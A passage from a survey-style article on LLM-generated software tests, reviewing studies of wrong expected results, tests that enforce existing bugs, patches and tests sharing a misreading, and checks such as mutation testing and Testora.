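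Hu and colleagues took 34 pull requests for which ChaCo had successfully added coverage and ran ChaCo's tests on both versions of the code. The tests showed a difference for 21 of them. DiffTestGen, using the same model, also found a difference for 21, although its union coverage was higher (64.5% compared with 52.0%). With GPT-5-mini, DiffTestGen found a difference for 28, so ChaCo's tests had missed an existing difference in at least 7 of the pull requests.

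Running untested code can still reveal a bug that nobody was looking for. Zhou and colleagues submitted 12 of ChaCo's tests to the projects, and the maintainers had accepted 8 by the time of publication. One of the tests called SciPy's function `zpk2tf` with a multi-dimensional array, which ran a branch that no test had executed. The test passed on the researchers' machine, but when SciPy's own checks ran it with several interchangeable array libraries, it failed with two of them because of a bug in that branch.

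## Stating the expected result when the code itself may be wrong

A test needs an expected result as well as an input. An agent can get one by running the code and copying the output, but the output shows what the code does, which may not be what it should do. The old loop returns 3 for {1, 2, 3}, and running it doesn't show that the right answer is 6.

Software researchers call this the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines it as telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Sometimes a formal specification gives the answer, or a tester can work it out from documentation or an earlier version of the program. Obvious faults such as crashes can be recognised without knowing the program's purpose. In all other cases a person has to decide which behaviour is correct, and a model that writes tests takes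 over that job.

Models seem to find it harder to state the expected result than to choose a valid input. In a small check for *Nexus* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, wrote tests from written descriptions of programs. On six of seven benchmarks, between 80% and 91% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected result, and the rest had an unsuitable input. Cai and colleagues found more poor inputs than wrong results, but their tests had to trigger a particular bug, while any valid input was enough in the *Nexus* check.

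### Two opposite errors

In the earlier string-counting example, GPT-5.2's test asserted the original program's result, although the code in its prompt no longer produced it (residual alignment).

Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, give an example of the opposite error. Their Python function `find_sum` wrongly returns `a + b + 1`. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot wrote five checks for it, and all five expect the function's wrong output, such as 4 for the inputs 1 and 2 and 301 for 100 and 200.

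Copilot evidently accounted for the extra 1, so it read the code correctly but got the function's purpose wrong, even though the name makes that purpose fairly clear. This kind of error is harder to notice because the test passes on the code Copilot was given, while GPT-5.2's test failed.

Whether GPT-5.2's test was wrong depends on which version of the program is right. If a developer had changed `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)` by accident, the test would have caught the bug, whether or not the model had detected the edit. The same is true of every test that Haroon and colleagues counted as residual alignment. A model that read every edit correctly and asserted the edited code's result would have scored perfectly in their study, but it would have caught none of the bugs if the edits had been accidents.

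### The misguidance effect

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often faulty code leads a model to assert the faulty behaviour. They ran each test on the faulty version of a method and on the developers' corrected version. A misguided test passes on the faulty version and fails on the corrected one. An effective (fail-to-pass) test does the reverse.

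According to Zhao and colleagues, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted every test that passed on faulty code as misguided. That overstates the problem, because a faulty method usually works for most inputs. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty version also passed on the corrected one.

The experiment tested 11 models, most of them from 2025, on 318 Java methods from Defects4J. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4. Two models ran both with and without reasoning, making 13 configurations. Each configuration wrote tests from a prompt with the faulty method and from an otherwise similar prompt with the corrected method.

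The Java method `StringUtils.equals` should compare the characters in two pieces of text even if they have different types. A faulty version calls the first object's own `equals` method, which returns false for a `String` and a `StringBuilder` that both contain "abc". A model given this version wrote a test asserting that the two are unequal.

With the faulty code, each configuration wrote on average 138 misguided tests (3.84% of its tests) and 104 effective ones (2.98%). With the corrected code, the averages were 16 misguided tests (0.46%) and 304 effective ones (8.51%). Nobody looking for an unknown bug has the corrected code, so the second result is not a realistic target. The models probably took the expected result from the code in both cases, and this worked when the code was right. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examines how models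 can likewise repeat the faults of code they have just written themselves.

When the code was faulty, 4.61% of the tests from reasoning configurations were misguided, compared with 2.94% from the others. Configurations that wrote a larger share of effective tests from correct code also tended to write a larger share of misguided tests from faulty code (a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is the maximum). This makes sense if the error depends on reading the code accurately, because a model has to work out what the faulty code does before it can write a test that expects that behavior.

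The researchers also examined the probabilities that models assign to tests. For a test T made of n tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and a piece of code C, they calculated

S(T, C) = (1/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

The score is the average log probability of each token in a test, given the code and the tokens before it. Three open models scored tests that other companies' models had written. With DeepSeek-V3, misguided tests averaged −1.21 when the prompt contained the faulty code and −1.31 when it contained the corrected code. The faulty code therefore made each token about 10% more likely on average. For effective tests, the score rose from −1.30 with the faulty code to −1.23 with the corrected code.

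### Replacing the code with a description

Zhao and colleagues then tried hiding the faulty code. A model first read the method and wrote a docstring, a comment describing what a method should do. They requested tests in a second prompt, which contained the docstring in place of the method's body. In a more elaborate version, the model first looked for mistakes and missing safeguards, then described the method as it should be. The table gives averages over the 13 configurations.

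| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 138 (3.84%) | 104 (2.98%) |
| Faulty code and docstring | 146 (3.80%) | 122 (3.17%) |
| Faulty code, with an instruction to look for bugs first | 174 (3.85%) | 138 (3.06%) |
| Neither the code nor a docstring | 64 (1.62%) | 95 (2.52%) |
| Docstring only | 113 (2.69%) | 187 (4.50%) |
| Docstring only, written after looking for bugs | 87 (1.91%) | 230 (4.98%) |

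Replacing the code with the docstring helped much more than giving the model both. Telling the model to look for bugs made little difference to either percentage while the faulty code remained in the prompt.

Without the code or a docstring, the models still saw the method's name, its parameters and the rest of the class. They wrote at least one effective test for 55 of the 318 methods on average, compared with 45 when they saw the faulty code. A name such as `equals` reveals a lot about a method's purpose. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, also found that older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, did better at stating expected results when tests had names written by developers instead of names generated by EvoSuite.

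In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a method inserts text into a web page without first escaping it (converting characters that have a special meaning in HTML). According to the simple docstring, the caller should pass text that is already escaped. This docstring led to three misguided tests and no effective ones, while the more elaborate docstring, which described a method that escapes the text itself, led to five effective tests and no misguided ones.

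The best method found only 87 of the 318 faults on average. Two people judged that 198 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's docstrings described the correct behaviour, but only 80 of those led to an effective test.

A model that looks for bugs can also find ones that don't exist. If `sum` skipped a checksum on purpose, as in the earlier example, a model might "correct" this in the docstring and then write a test that fails on correct code. The share of tests that failed on both versions rose slightly, from 16.4% with the faulty code to 18.2% with the more elaborate docstring.

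The models may also have known some of these methods from training, since Defects4J consists of public projects. Zhao and colleagues argue that the improvement from docstrings is evidence that the models were not recalling memorised tests. But a model that remembers a popular library could describe its correct behaviour from memory, which would produce the same improvement. The approach may work less well on private code.

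### Discarding the tests that fail

Many test-writing tools keep a test only if it passes on the current code. Harman and colleagues call the result the "Regression Only Trap", because such tests can catch later bugs but not the ones already in the code.

Mathews and Nagappan tested this design in December 2024 on 287 faulty programs written by students in an introductory Python course. They compared Copilot, which did not run its tests, with two tools running on GPT-4o. CoverAgent discards failing tests and tells the model to avoid similar ones, while CoverUp has the model repair them. They recovered the rejected tests and ran all the tests on both the faulty programs and reference solutions.

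| Faulty program | Reference solution | Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | 194 | 470, rejected | 400, rejected |
| fails | fails | 66 | 1,296, rejected | 235, rejected |
| passes | passes | 15 | 116 | 29 |
| passes | fails | 12 | 171 | 62 |

Of the test sets the tools finally delivered, 59.6% from CoverAgent and 68.1% from CoverUp asserted a bug as correct behavior, compared with 4.2% from Copilot. This comparison exaggerates the difference because Copilot's total includes sets that failed on the faulty program. Of the 27 Copilot sets that passed, 12 (44%) asserted the bug. The filter's larger effect is to remove the tests in the first row, which had found the bug.

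Mathews and Nagappan saw the same thing with a real fault in SymPy. For more than three years, its Morse code table was missing the dot at the start of the code for the digit 1. When given the faulty version, both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

The filter exists because failing tests are often wrong. CoverAgent rejected 1,296 tests that also failed on the reference solution, almost three times as many as it rejected for exposing a bug. Any test that fails on a correct program is a false alarm. The system at Meta described earlier sends some failures to engineers instead of discarding them. Becker and colleagues report that engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, but automatic checks had already cut the number of failures people had to review by about 70%.

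### Fault-enforcing tests in a project's history

A test that asserts a bug can also hinder a later fix, because the test fails when someone corrects the bug. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, October 2026) calls this a fault-enforcing test. It reports how often Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, wrote such tests for 145 pull requests to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas.

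They treated the code after each pull request as correct and put faults into it:

1. They made 60,780 mutants by changing an operator, a constant or a returned value in or near the functions that the pull request had edited.
2. They dropped every mutant that the project's own tests caught, since developers would probably have noticed that fault before accepting the pull request.
3. They showed a model the correct and the faulty function, and kept the mutant only if the model could write a test that told them apart within eight attempts.

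Claude then received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it and the diff between them, but not the correct version. It had up to six turns to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed. Ordinary tools would discard a test that still failed after the sixth turn, but the researchers kept it if it ran the changed lines.

| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
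| Faults with a test | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |
| Test enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Test reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Test passes on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Test fails on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Fault-enforcing tests that still pass only on the faulty code at the end | 85.5% | 82.8% | 90.9% |

In one SciPy example, the injected fault reverses a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with the default settings raises an error. Claude's test asserts that this call raises an error. Depending on the project, between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error of some kind.

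The instruction to make the test pass contributes to these results. A test that passes on the faulty code cannot reveal the fault, so all the fault-revealing tests come from cases in which Claude ran out of turns before making the test pass. Of the 5,389 tests that still failed on the faulty code, 626 (12%) revealed the fault. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this instruction from the model's tendency to treat the code as correct.

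To see how long the fault-enforcing tests lasted, the researchers put each fault back into the code after every later pull request in their sample and reran its test. They followed the tests for a median of four to nine months, depending on the project. At the end, between 83% and 91% still passed only on the faulty code. Almost all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty lines, so the figures mostly reflect how much of the code stayed the same. They do not measure how long a real bug would survive, because someone might find and fix it. The developers' own tests caught the fault at some point in 36.3% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6.1% of Qiskit cases and 7.6% of pandas cases.

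The injected faults are also simpler than many real bugs, and some were obviously unrealistic, which may have made them easier to reveal. The percentages apply only to faults that the project's tests had missed and that a model could detect when shown both versions. The researchers did not test a stronger model, which might recognise more of the faults, or might more reliably follow the instruction to make the test pass and so write more tests that expect the faulty behaviour.

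### When recording current behaviour is legitimate

Some tests are supposed to record what a program does, right or wrong. Feathers (2002), in *Working Effectively With Legacy Code*, recommends writing them before reorganising old code that has no tests. In these tests, "correct behavior is defined by what the set of classes did yesterday". Users may depend on that behaviour, and if a recorded result turns out to be wrong, the developer can deal with it separately. Feathers thought a program could generate such tests, though some of them might not be worth keeping permanently.

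Suppose a developer wants to speed up the old `sum` method, and nobody has noticed that it skips the last number. A test that expects 3 for {1, 2, 3} is useful. If the faster version returns 6, the test fails, and the developer learns that the behaviour has changed and may discover the old fault. When someone later applies the loop patch, the test should fail, and the developer can change the expected result from 3 to 6.

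This defence holds if the test records how the code behaved before a change, the change is meant to preserve that behaviour, and people respond to a failure by checking which version is right. It does not hold if a model copies the expected result from the new code and someone takes the pass as evidence that the change is correct, because such a test would pass whatever the patch did. Charoosaei and colleagues ran their fault-enforcing tests on the code from before each pull request. In 99.8% of the cases they could compare, the faulty behaviour was new, so the tests were not protecting anything users had come to rely on.

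Harman and colleagues support tests that guard against future changes, but they want an engineer to confirm first that each test should pass on the current code. In one of their examples, a new product in a database should start with an empty list of suppliers. The test checks `not locs`, which in Python is true for both an empty list and `None`. If the program already returns `None` by mistake, the test passes and will keep passing while the fault remains. A stricter test that requires a list of length zero would fail immediately, but a tool that keeps only passing tests would discard it.

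## What a passing test is worth when one model writes both patch and test

A coding agent that repairs a bug often writes a test to check its own patch. If it has misread the bug, the same mistake can shape both the patch and the test. Suppose a model receives the original `sum` method, whose loop skips the last number, with a report of wrong totals for large orders. It decides that the total overflows, so it changes the total and the return type to `long` and leaves the loop alone. It then writes a test with the input {2147483647, 1, 0} and the expected result 2147483648.

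The test fails on the old method, where the total wraps around to −2147483648, and passes on the model's patch. Based on these two results, it looks like a successful fail-to-pass test. But the patched method still skips the last number and returns 3 for {1, 2, 3}. The test misses this bug because its array ends in zero. The test also fails on the developer's correct fix, which repairs the loop but keeps the `int`, so the total still wraps around.

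A shared mistake can also leave the patch and the test incomplete. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition may change how the function handles non-empty lists and then test it on a non-empty list. The test's expected result may be correct, but the original bug remains.

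### Nine tests that looked like successes

In their study of bug repair, Cai and colleagues labelled 185 failures, and found nine tests among them like the one on {2147483647, 1, 0}. Each failed on both the faulty program and the developer fix but passed on the model's own patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 wrote four each. The 13 tests that checked only part of a fix resemble the empty-list example.

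Nine of 185 is only 5%, but an agent that can run code would detect most of the other failures, because the test doesn't compile, passes on the faulty program, or fails on the agent's own patch. These nine tests compiled, failed on the faulty program, and passed on the model's patch, so only the developer fix showed that they were wrong.

The nine tests also make up a larger share of the tests that appeared to confirm a repair. Of the 269 tests sampled, 97 failed on the faulty program and passed on the developer fix. Even if all 97 also passed on the model's patch, the nine would be about 8% of the tests that appeared to confirm a repair. The true share may be higher, because some of the 31 tests labelled "wrong expected output" may also have passed on the model's patch.

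### From a passing test to a probability

How much a pass is worth depends on how often wrong patches pass. Let p be the probability that a patch is correct before anyone tests it, a the chance that a correct patch passes, and b the chance that a wrong patch passes. A patch is both correct and passing with probability pa, and both wrong and passing with probability (1 − p)b. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a passing patch is correct is

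P(correct | pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If a and b are equal, this equals p, and the pass provides no information. The table uses illustrative values, with p = 0.5 throughout.

| Situation | a | b | Probability that a passing patch is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test usually distinguishes correct from wrong patches | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 30% of tests pass whatever the patch does | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
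| In addition, patch and test often share a misreading | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

In the second row, 30% of the tests always pass and the other 70% behave as in the first row, so a is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 and b is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2. The 30% assumption is not extreme, since 46.0% of the comparable passing checks in Xu and Wu's experiment were uninformative. In the third row, so many wrong patches pass that the result barely differs from the 0.5 before testing.

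In the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, tests by GPT-5.6-sol accepted on average 50.2% of the correct candidate patches for a task and rejected 88.6% of the incorrect ones. With p = 0.5, a pass would raise the probability that the patch is correct to about 0.81. Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 76.5% and rejected 74.1%, which gives about 0.75. A pass from GPT-5.6-sol's tests is stronger evidence, but those tests also reject about half of the correct patches.

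These candidates came from many different models and agents. When a model writes the test for its own patch, b is probably higher, because the test and the patch are more likely to share a mistake.

### Why more tests may not help

More tests help a lot if they are wrong in different ways. With the values in the second row, three independent passes would raise the probability from 0.68 to 0.90.

Now suppose that 64% of the wrong patches come from a misreading that all the tests share, so these patches pass every test. The other 36% pass any single test with probability 0.44. This gives b = 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.44, or about 0.80, as in the third row. With three tests, b falls only to 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.44³, or about 0.67. A correct patch passes all three with probability 0.93³, or about 0.80, so the probability that a passing patch is correct rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. That probability can't exceed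 0.61 however many tests the model adds, even if correct patches always pass.

In the loop example, the model could add the tests {2147483647, 2, 0} and {2000000000, 2000000000, 0}. Both would fail on the old method and pass on the wrong patch, and neither would reveal the skipped number.

Human programmers have the same problem. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises Knight and Leveson's (1986) classic finding that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained that different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone.

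*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) applies this to coding agents. A second agent that writes the tests reduces shared errors only if it doesn't pick up the first agent's interpretation, for example by reading its code or explanation. Two agents running on the same model may still make the same mistakes because they have the same training.

### Wrong patches that pass the model's tests

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how often a patch passes a model's test but is wrong. They used 449 issues from real Python projects and two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model wrote a patch using one tool and a test using another, basing the test on the issue report and the old code. The researchers then ran the developers' tests, which the model had not seen.

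If a patch failed the model's test, the model could then revise the patch, the test or both, for up to 15 rounds.

| Model | Patches that passed the model's test | Wrong among them | Passed, including revised patches | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision made 22 more of Claude's patches pass, but 14 of these were wrong. Of the other eight, one had already been correct before revision, and revision broke two correct patches elsewhere, so the net gain was only five solved issues. In 18 of the 22 cases, the model changed only the code, not the test. A wrong patch has another chance to pass in each new round, so a pass after revision is weaker evidence that the patch is correct than a pass on the first attempt.

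The researchers also tried hiding the test from the model during revision so that it couldn't tailor the patch to the test's wording. When Claude was given the least information, 14 of its revised patches passed, but 8 of those were still wrong.

The experiment doesn't show how many of these errors came from a shared misreading. A test that checks too little would also accept wrong patches, and no other model wrote tests for the same patches as a comparison.

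### Writing the code before the test

Konstantinou and colleagues (July 2026) isolated one way for an error to spread, in which the model sees its own faulty code before it writes the test. They used five smaller or older models: Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model wrote ten solutions to each task in three collections of Python problems. They kept solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, and dropped those that failed more than half of the reference tests. For each task, they chose the remaining solution with the fewest failures, so the faults were relatively hard to find.

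In one setting, the models wrote tests in the same conversation in which they had written the faulty code. In another, they started a new conversation with only the task description. A set of tests counted as detecting the fault if a test failed on the faulty solution and passed on the reference solution. The models detected about 14% of the faults in the first setting and about 25% in the second.

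Adding the faulty code to a fresh prompt had a similar effect. Compared with giving the model only the description, detection was on average 13.2 percentage points lower with both the description and the code, and 15.1 points lower with only the code. The description therefore helped very little once the model could see the code.

Asking the model to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check its own tests did not solve the problem, and neither did writing more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 7,789 tests when it checked its own tests against a series of questions and 4,374 when it worked from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults.

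The description-only tests probably detected more faults because models that had seen the faulty code more often stated the wrong expected result. Coverage doesn't explain the difference, because most settings covered more than 95% of the lines. The inputs don't explain it either, because those in the description-only tests were often less likely than those in the other tests to make the faulty and correct solutions behave differently.

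Even without the code, the models missed about three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had selected hard ones. But each model was also writing tests for a task it had already solved incorrectly, and it could misunderstand the description again even in a fresh conversation. The study did not have one model test another's code, so it can't show how much of the problem would remain if a different model wrote the tests.

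A study of engineering software suggests that shared errors are common but not the main reason for misplaced confidence. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 runs in which agents submitted wrong code for simulating how structures bend and vibrate. In 28.5% of the runs, the agent's tests shared an error with its code. In 73.1%, the tests did not cover enough of the task, and in 70.3%, the agent relied on general plausibility checks. A run could have more than one of these problems. Language models classified the runs, using categories the researchers had developed.

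The 28.5% is much higher than the 5% in Cai and colleagues' sample, but the two figures measure different things. Hamdi and colleagues looked only at agents that had finished and submitted wrong code, whereas many of the tests in the other sample had never compiled.

### Do agents' own tests improve their patches?

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that wrote new test files with agents that mostly did not, using 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had checked. Under the normal prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the issues and created test files for only 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created test files for 97.6%.

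These are different models, so the researchers also changed the prompt for each model separately.

| Model | Change to the prompt | Issues solved before | Issues solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write new tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write new tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | don't write new tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | don't write new tests | 300 | 291 |

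None of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Without new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer issues but processed 49.0% fewer input tokens. The uncertainty is large enough that its tests could have raised its solve rate by several percentage points or not at all.

The experiment concerns only new test files, because the agents could still run the project's own tests and try out short pieces of code. Many of the new files weren't strict tests, since they contained more statements that print a value for the agent to inspect than assertions that check one.

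Tests have a clearer effect when an agent has to respond to them. Tao and colleagues had one agent write a test from the issue report, without seeing any patch. If a second agent's patch failed the test, that agent revised the patch for up to five rounds but could not change the test. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved.

| Model writing the patch | No generated test | Test by the same model | Test by GPT-5.6-sol | Developers' test |
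|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 81.5% | 85.7% | (same) | 89.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 61.2% | 57.3% | 65.3% | 69.4% |

The smaller model, Qwen, did worse with its own tests than with none. Only 22.2% of Qwen's tests met the fail-to-pass criterion, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6-sol's, so many probably led the agent to change a correct patch. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, GPT-5.6-sol's own tests raised its score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the developers' tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that issues in SWE-bench Pro require several changes in behaviour and that one generated test may check only a few of them.

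Poor tests are not always harmful. In *REAgent* (2026), a system that works out an issue's requirements before repairing it, 23% to 46% of the generated tests were correct, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers concluded that even these imperfect tests helped to resolve issues. How an agent responds to a failure may matter as much as the share of correct tests.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents series of 20 requests to change real Python projects. The agents decided when each request was finished, and hidden tests then checked the result. In the first attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 84.0% of the requests and GPT-6 Astra completed 75.2%. Some failures may stem from earlier mistakes, since each request built on the agent's previous work.

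The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance that a finished request contained a mistake. When models judged whether a finished implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time. In a separate experiment, after each failed request, the agent was told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair its work. The average share of series that ended with every hidden test passing rose from 51% to 59%, so some agents could evidently have fixed their mistakes if they had known about them.

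An agent's tests can still be useful to the project later. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) measured this by putting 1,962 small artificial bugs into patched code from SWE-bench Verified. The tests that agents had added caught 68.1% of the bugs, while the tests that the benchmark uses to judge patches caught 77.1%. The agents' tests also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. But agents wrote most of their tests after the fix, so some may only record what the patch does.

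### Tests written by people have gaps too

All these comparisons use developer-written tests as the reference, but those tests also accept some wrong patches. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) slightly changed the behaviour of the developer fixes in SWE-bench Verified. For 77% of the tasks, at least one altered version still passed all the benchmark's tests.

In one case, the developers changed the output format of Django's `escape()` function and updated `urlize()`, which reads that output. The repair agent Trae changed only `escape()`. Its patch passed because the developers' test never called `urlize()`. Developers often write a fix and its tests together, so they can overlook the same thing in both, just as a model can.

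The 77% measures how many tasks have gaps in their tests, not how often agents write faulty patches that those tests miss. Li and colleagues generated 1,014 additional tests for 211 of the tasks and used them to recheck the ten best agents, whose scores fell by between 4.2% and 9.0%.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied three repair tools' patches that had passed the benchmark. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for each issue. When the researchers ran all the project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

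The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write tests to distinguish each patch from the developer fix, a method they call PatchDiff. The tests revealed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not necessarily an error, because an issue report may allow several solutions. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6% to be definitely wrong. One patch to SymPy stopped a false error about imaginary coordinates by skipping the check in certain cases, so the library accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

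Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the patches that passed the benchmark were wrong. Ahmed and colleagues found error rates of 21.8% and 33.0% among patches that had passed a model's own test. The studies used different tools and models, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much better the developers' tests are. Ahmed and colleagues also relied on developers' tests to identify wrong patches, so they probably missed some.

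## Which checks catch a misreading, and which do not

Even the developers' tests accept some wrong patches, so a test that passes still needs checking. The easiest check is to run it on the code before and after the patch, which anyone testing a finished patch can do. This exposes pass-to-pass tests, which pass on both versions, such as the one on {2147483647, 0}. Comparing the two versions' outputs directly, as DiffTestGen does, can also make a good input useful when the test's expected result is wrong.

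But this check doesn't catch the lucky test on {1000000000, 1000000000}, or the test on {2147483647, 1, 0} if the model also wrote the mistaken `long` patch. When a test fails on both versions, either the test or the patch may be wrong.

### Coverage and mutants

A coverage check catches only tests that never run the changed code. All four tests of the loop patch run that code, so the check flags none of them.

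Running tests on mutants is a more demanding check. The table shows what four mutants of the corrected `sum` method return. A test catches a mutant by failing on it.

| Mutant | {1, 2, 3}, expects 6 | {2147483647, 0}, expects 2147483647 | {1000000000, 1000000000}, expects 2000000000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops one element early | 3, caught | 2147483647, escapes | 1000000000, caught |
| adds `a[0]` on every pass | 3, caught | −2, caught | 2000000000, escapes |
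| subtracts instead of adding | −6, caught | −2147483647, caught | −2000000000, caught |
| starts at position 1 | 5, caught | 0, caught | 1000000000, caught |

(The test on {2147483647, 1} fails on the corrected method itself, so it can't take part.)

A careless programmer could write the `a[0]` mutant as a patch. The test on {1000000000, 1000000000} does not catch it because both elements are the same, and the model chose them only for their size. Mutants can therefore expose a weakness in a test that meets the fail-to-pass criterion by luck.

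The list of mutants that a test misses is more informative than its overall score. Both tests based on the overflow misreading catch three of the four mutants, or 75%, but one of them misses the mutant that is the old, faulty method, so it cannot detect the patch.

Mutation testing also starts from the current code. Suppose a model sees only the old method and writes a test that expects 3 for {1, 2, 3}. Mutants of the old method that add `a[0]`, subtract, or start at position 1 return 2, −3 and 2, so the test catches them all. It also rejects the mutant whose loop runs to the end, which is the correct program, so a test that asserts a fault can get a perfect mutation score.

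### What high scores leave out

In October 2026, *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* examined what such scores miss in 14,320 tests. GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemini-3.6-flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote the tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four prompting methods. The researchers scored the 10,329 tests that ran successfully.

They looked separately at the inputs, the paths through the code and the assertions. For inputs, they checked whether the tests included special values suggested by a parameter's type or by comparisons in the code. For paths and assertions, they made targeted mutants and counted only those that the tests caught.

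| What the test should include or notice | Average score |
|---|---|
| the inputs `true` and `false` | over 93% |
| an empty text or collection as input | 38.8% |
| null as input | 34.8% |
| a negative number as input | 23.8% |
| removal of the default case in a `switch` | 31.2% |
| removal of the code that handles an exception | 10.0% |
| a changed return value | 84.2% |
| a changed type of exception | 62.5% |
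| a returned object rebuilt with default values | 32.5% |

The last three rows cover only behaviour that a test had already reached.

An ordinary mutation score can make tests look much better. For `if` conditions, the widely used tool PIT gave 92.7%, compared with 44.8% on the researchers' scale. The researchers forced each condition to be always true and then always false, and gave full credit only if a test caught both changes. PIT also made mutants for only 1.4% of the statements that raise an exception, so its score barely measures how well tests check them.

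The study's example of a gap in coverage is the condition `if (obj == null || obj.isEmpty())`. Tests with an empty string and a non-empty one make the condition true once and false once, but never supply null. If a patch had added the null check, these tests would run the changed line, take both branches and pass on the code before and after the patch.

The low scores don't measure misreadings directly, and some of the missing inputs may not matter. The researchers expected the tests to include a null input for every parameter that could hold one, whether or not the function was meant to accept null. Their analysis also couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments, so the tests may have included more special values than the scores reflect.

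Better prompts can recover some of the missing coverage. GPT-5.4 covered null in 33% of cases with a plain prompt, 66% when it planned the test first, and 69% when it also received a list of escaped mutants. The list helped more with negative numbers, raising coverage from 43% with planning alone to 62%.

### Testora: was the difference intended?

A description of the patch shows what the developer wanted, which coverage and mutants do not. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) uses it to judge differences in behaviour. The tool, Testora, has a model write up to 40 short programs that use the changed functions, then runs each on the old and new versions. It repeats the runs to rule out random variation and shortens any program whose outputs differ.

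A model then receives the program and both outputs, along with the pull request's title, description, discussion and diff. It answers five questions:

- Is the difference significant, or only a detail such as the wording of an error message?
- Could randomness explain it?
- Does the program use only public functions?
- Are its inputs legal according to the documentation?
- Does the difference match the developer's intention?

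Testora reports a difference only if it is significant, repeatable and unintended, and if the program uses public functions with legal inputs.

One SciPy pull request added support for other kinds of arrays to a function that calculates entropy. The function then returned 2.5285 instead of 2.3588 for the same list of whole numbers. The pull request's description gave no reason for a different result, so Testora reported it, and the developers later fixed the bug.

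With its default model, GPT-4o-mini, Testora found 19 pull requests that had introduced a bug and 11 that had fixed one by accident. Pradel also tested the classification on 164 differences, 25 of them unintended. It identified 15 of the unintended ones (60%) and raised 11 false alarms, so 58% of its reports were correct, compared with 15% if it had reported every difference.

This method cannot detect a fault that the patch leaves unchanged, such as the skipped number in the mistaken `long` patch. Both versions return 3 for {1, 2, 3}, so there is no difference to classify. Large totals do change, but that change was requested in the issue report.

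### PatchGuru: writing the intention as code

*PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn the developer's intention into assertions that a computer can check. It handles Python pull requests that change a single function.

1. The tool collects the description, the discussion and any linked issues, and a model picks out the parts that concern the change.
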